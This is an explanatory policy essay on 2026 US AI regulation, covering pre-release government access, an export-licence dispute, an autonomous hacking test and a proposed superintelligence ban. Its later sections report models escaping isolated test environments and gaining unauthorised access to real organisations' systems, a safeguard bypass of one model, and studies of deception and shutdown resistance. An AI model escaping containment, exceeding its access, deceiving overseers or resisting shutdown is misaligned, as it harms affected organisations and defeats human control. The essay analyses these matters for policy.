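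Some reasons for a compute threshold would still hold even if computation became a poor guide to danger. The threshold would still identify developers with a lot of money, who can most easily afford the paperwork, and governments could use it to learn who is carrying out the largest training runs. These reasons are enough to justify requiring a company to publish a safety plan, but not forbidding it to release its model, which would be justified only if the model were dangerous.

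### Government access before release

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, addresses a scenario in which a company releases a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and attackers use it against banks or power grids before the owners can fix the flaws. The order assumes that such models add substantially to what attackers can do, and that defenders can benefit from a short head start.

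The order defines the models it covers by what they can do. It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the level at which the order would cover a model, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. This avoids using compute as a proxy for ability, although a test is a proxy too. Developers would voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, who could then use it to protect critical infrastructure. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

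The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by blocking everyone's access to both models. A second letter, on 26 June, made an exception for certain trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions in late July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

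The evidence behind the letter was thin. Researchers at Amazon had found what may have been a narrow way to get around Fable's safeguards and have the model describe security flaws in websites. Katie Moussouris, who runs a computer security company, said such information is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

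The letter's legal basis was also weak. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review argues that export-control law is a poor fit, partly because the government had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that the department often sends such letters but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so the department didn't have to justify its decision the way the highway safety agency had to in *State Farm*.

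The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the government's steps together amount to licensing in practice. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October the framework was still unpublished and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Unless outsiders know what finding brings a model under the rules, they can't tell when new evidence has weakened the case for those rules. De Mooy (2026) accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle. She suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the thresholds, as export rules did for years for encryption strength.

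### A forecast that was too low

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected automated tools for finding software flaws to favour defenders, but whether they do depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws. Suppose a company's software has 100 flaws. Attackers have a 10% chance of finding each one, and the company has a 20% chance of fixing it first, so attackers have 8 flaws to exploit on average. A new model then raises the attackers' chance to 50%. They would have 5 flaws to exploit on average if the company used the model to fix 90% first, but 30 if it fixed only 40%. The same model would therefore make a software company that fixes flaws quickly safer, but leave a hospital that rarely updates its computers more open to attack.

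AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a December test in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. Earlier tests had contained a route for the model to find, but the designers of this one had not deliberately left any. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, protected administrator accounts, and software to detect attacks. The models started with access to the network but no passwords or other credentials, and had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password in the research section.

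GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and technical problems cut short a twelfth, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which is still very high. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

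Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models pose as machines already inside it. Help Net Security reports that, unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services.

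The absence of defenders in AISI's test may matter most, because evasion is where GPT-6 Astra had made the least progress. In Irregular's earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 52% of tasks that involved evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had improved at finding and exploiting flaws. It also failed against fully hardened targets. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AISI's result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

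Even with these limits, the result strengthens the case that AI adds to what attackers can do. It also shows that a forecast can be too low. In December 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would be about 2.8 times as long after a year. The AI Security Institute kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress overtook them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released that year would solve this test.

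A government that waits because it expects slow progress is also relying on a forecast. If that forecast is too low, the government will reject worthwhile measures, and it may be slow to notice the mistake. Companies have a strong incentive to find flaws in a forecast used to regulate them, but far fewer people have a reason to check one that led a government to do nothing.

The test doesn't show that the Commerce Department's letter was right, though, because that dispute was about how well Fable's safeguards worked, and AISI tested other models with the safeguards off. The result suggests that a failure of safeguards would be more harmful, but not that one was likely. It gives more support to early access, but it doesn't establish that 30 days is long enough. In July 2026, American evaluators judged a Chinese model that anyone could download to be comparable overall to an American one released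 about six months earlier, National Law Review reports. If hacking ability spreads at a similar pace, review before release can give defenders some months but can't keep the ability from attackers.

Early access would still have some value if the danger turned out to be small, because the government and its partners would find and fix flaws that ordinary criminals could use. Haigh's advice is also useful whether the danger is large or small. He told organisations to fix flaws within hours, disconnect old systems they can't maintain, and practise recovering from an attack. He acknowledged that this advice wasn't new but said it had become more urgent.

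### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much more restrictive proposal on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be forced to dissolve. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

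The main scenario is that AI systems take over the work of improving AI, soon far exceed human abilities, and escape human control. This scenario justifies a ban only if such a process is possible, people probably could not control the result, and the ban would stop it. The sponsors also give other reasons. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans", and Sanders objected to letting a handful of technology executives write their own rules, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. These concerns would remain if people learned to control superintelligence, but they might then justify rules about who may own and use it rather than a ban.

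The sponsors' summary defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Their press release describes AI that exceeds human performance across *most* domains, a much higher standard. The best models on sale in late 2026 arguably already meet the first definition. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a capability nobody could test directly.

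The bill also targets "precursor" traits, abilities that a system might show on the way to superintelligence. The dangerous abilities its sponsors name include subverting shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, developing biochemical weapons, and developing new AI in place of people. A ban on precursors can apply before anyone recognises superintelligence. But each trait is a proxy that, like a compute threshold, could become misspecified. A model that can break into a network for a criminal can also test that network for its owner, so banning the ability would deprive defenders of a useful tool.

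### Forecasts of self-improvement

In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement between 2027 and 2035. Its *AI 2027* scenario put the loop near the start of that range, although the writers' own best guesses were somewhat later. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said that progress had been slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

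The two sides disagree less about whether AI will speed up AI research than about how much this matters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, and think hospitals, courts and other careful institutions will take a long time to adopt the results. The AI Futures Project accepts that the increase will be continuous but points out that it can still be very fast. It also argues that AI would speed up AI research inside AI companies, which already use their own newest models and face little regulation, so slow adoption by hospitals would not hold it back.

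Some evidence from 2026 supports the faster view. As described earlier, Anthropic had difficulty ruling out that its best model could do an entry-level researcher's job. In AISI's hacking test, the OpenAI models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier network tests. This is research, though in a field where a model can quickly check whether it has succeeded. These results don't show how much faster AI as a whole would improve, because AI research also needs scarce computing power, a limit that better researchers can't immediately remove.

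### Evidence on loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is the most systematic assessment of the evidence on whether AI could escape human control. It examined 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI do so, such as deceiving people, copying itself and resisting shutdown. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the right property, covered it fully, and would apply outside the laboratory. A study that failed badly on any of these criteria counted only as speculative evidence.

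They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a judgement about the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Deception had the most support, with seven assessments. The two studies of AI copying itself pointed in opposite directions. The evidence was slightly against *situational awareness*, a model's ability to understand and use facts about itself and its circumstances, but more generous scoring changed that verdict. No study did well on whether its results would apply in the real world.

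The biology trial described earlier was weak evidence, but it made large effects on novices' success less likely. The studies of loss of control are harder to interpret, because they mostly found signs of the properties but in artificial settings. Someone who thought loss of control had a 10% chance before reading the review has little reason to raise or lower that estimate much. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test would itself be dangerous. They recommend sustained investment in better tests rather than dismissal or alarm.

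The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models reached the internet from third-party evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The sponsors cited these incidents as reasons for their bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The incidents affected real systems, which partly addresses the complaint about artificial settings. They show that containment can fail, but they are weaker evidence that AI will seek power, because a model might break out of a test merely to complete its assigned task.

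### A later date and the case for a ban

If superintelligence is further away than the bill's supporters fear, the case for the pause weakens much more than the case for the permanent ban. The pause would immediately hold back systems that people already want to use and improve, while its benefit depends on what developers would otherwise have built during those years.

Suppose a new agency would need three years to hire staff and write rules, and superintelligence has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The table shows the chance that it arrives before the agency is ready for each median forecast.

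| Median forecast | Chance of arrival within three years |
| --- | --- |
| 5 years away | 34% |
| 10 years away | 19% |
| 20 years away | 10% |

If the pause were justified only when the chance of a surprise before the government is ready exceeded 15%, it would still be justified after the median forecast moved from five years to ten, but not after it moved to twenty. That chance matters more than the date forecasters call most likely. AISI failed to predict its own test result, which is a reason not to set the chance too low.

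A permanent ban on superintelligent AI does little harm while no such system exists, provided the definition is narrow enough to exclude existing AI. If superintelligence arrived later than forecast, the ban's benefits would be delayed, but so would most of its drawbacks. A later arrival would also be a reason to spend more time on the definition, as Congress should have done with digital recording. However, a ban may be easier to pass before anyone owns a superintelligent system and could lose a lot of money.

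Evidence about how the harm would happen could undermine the case for the ban. If self-improvement levelled off well short of superintelligence, there would be nothing to ban. If researchers learned to control superintelligent systems reliably, the ban would prevent enormous benefits to avoid a manageable danger, even if the forecast date was exactly right. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI researcher who supports the bill, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times. That reason holds whenever superintelligence might arrive, but only while nobody knows how to make the good outcome likely.

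The ban's success also depends on other countries. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, but Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If only the United States stopped, a foreign developer might build the same system months or years later. The ban is less urgent if the slower forecasts are right, but it is also more likely to work, because governments need years to negotiate a treaty and work out how to enforce it.
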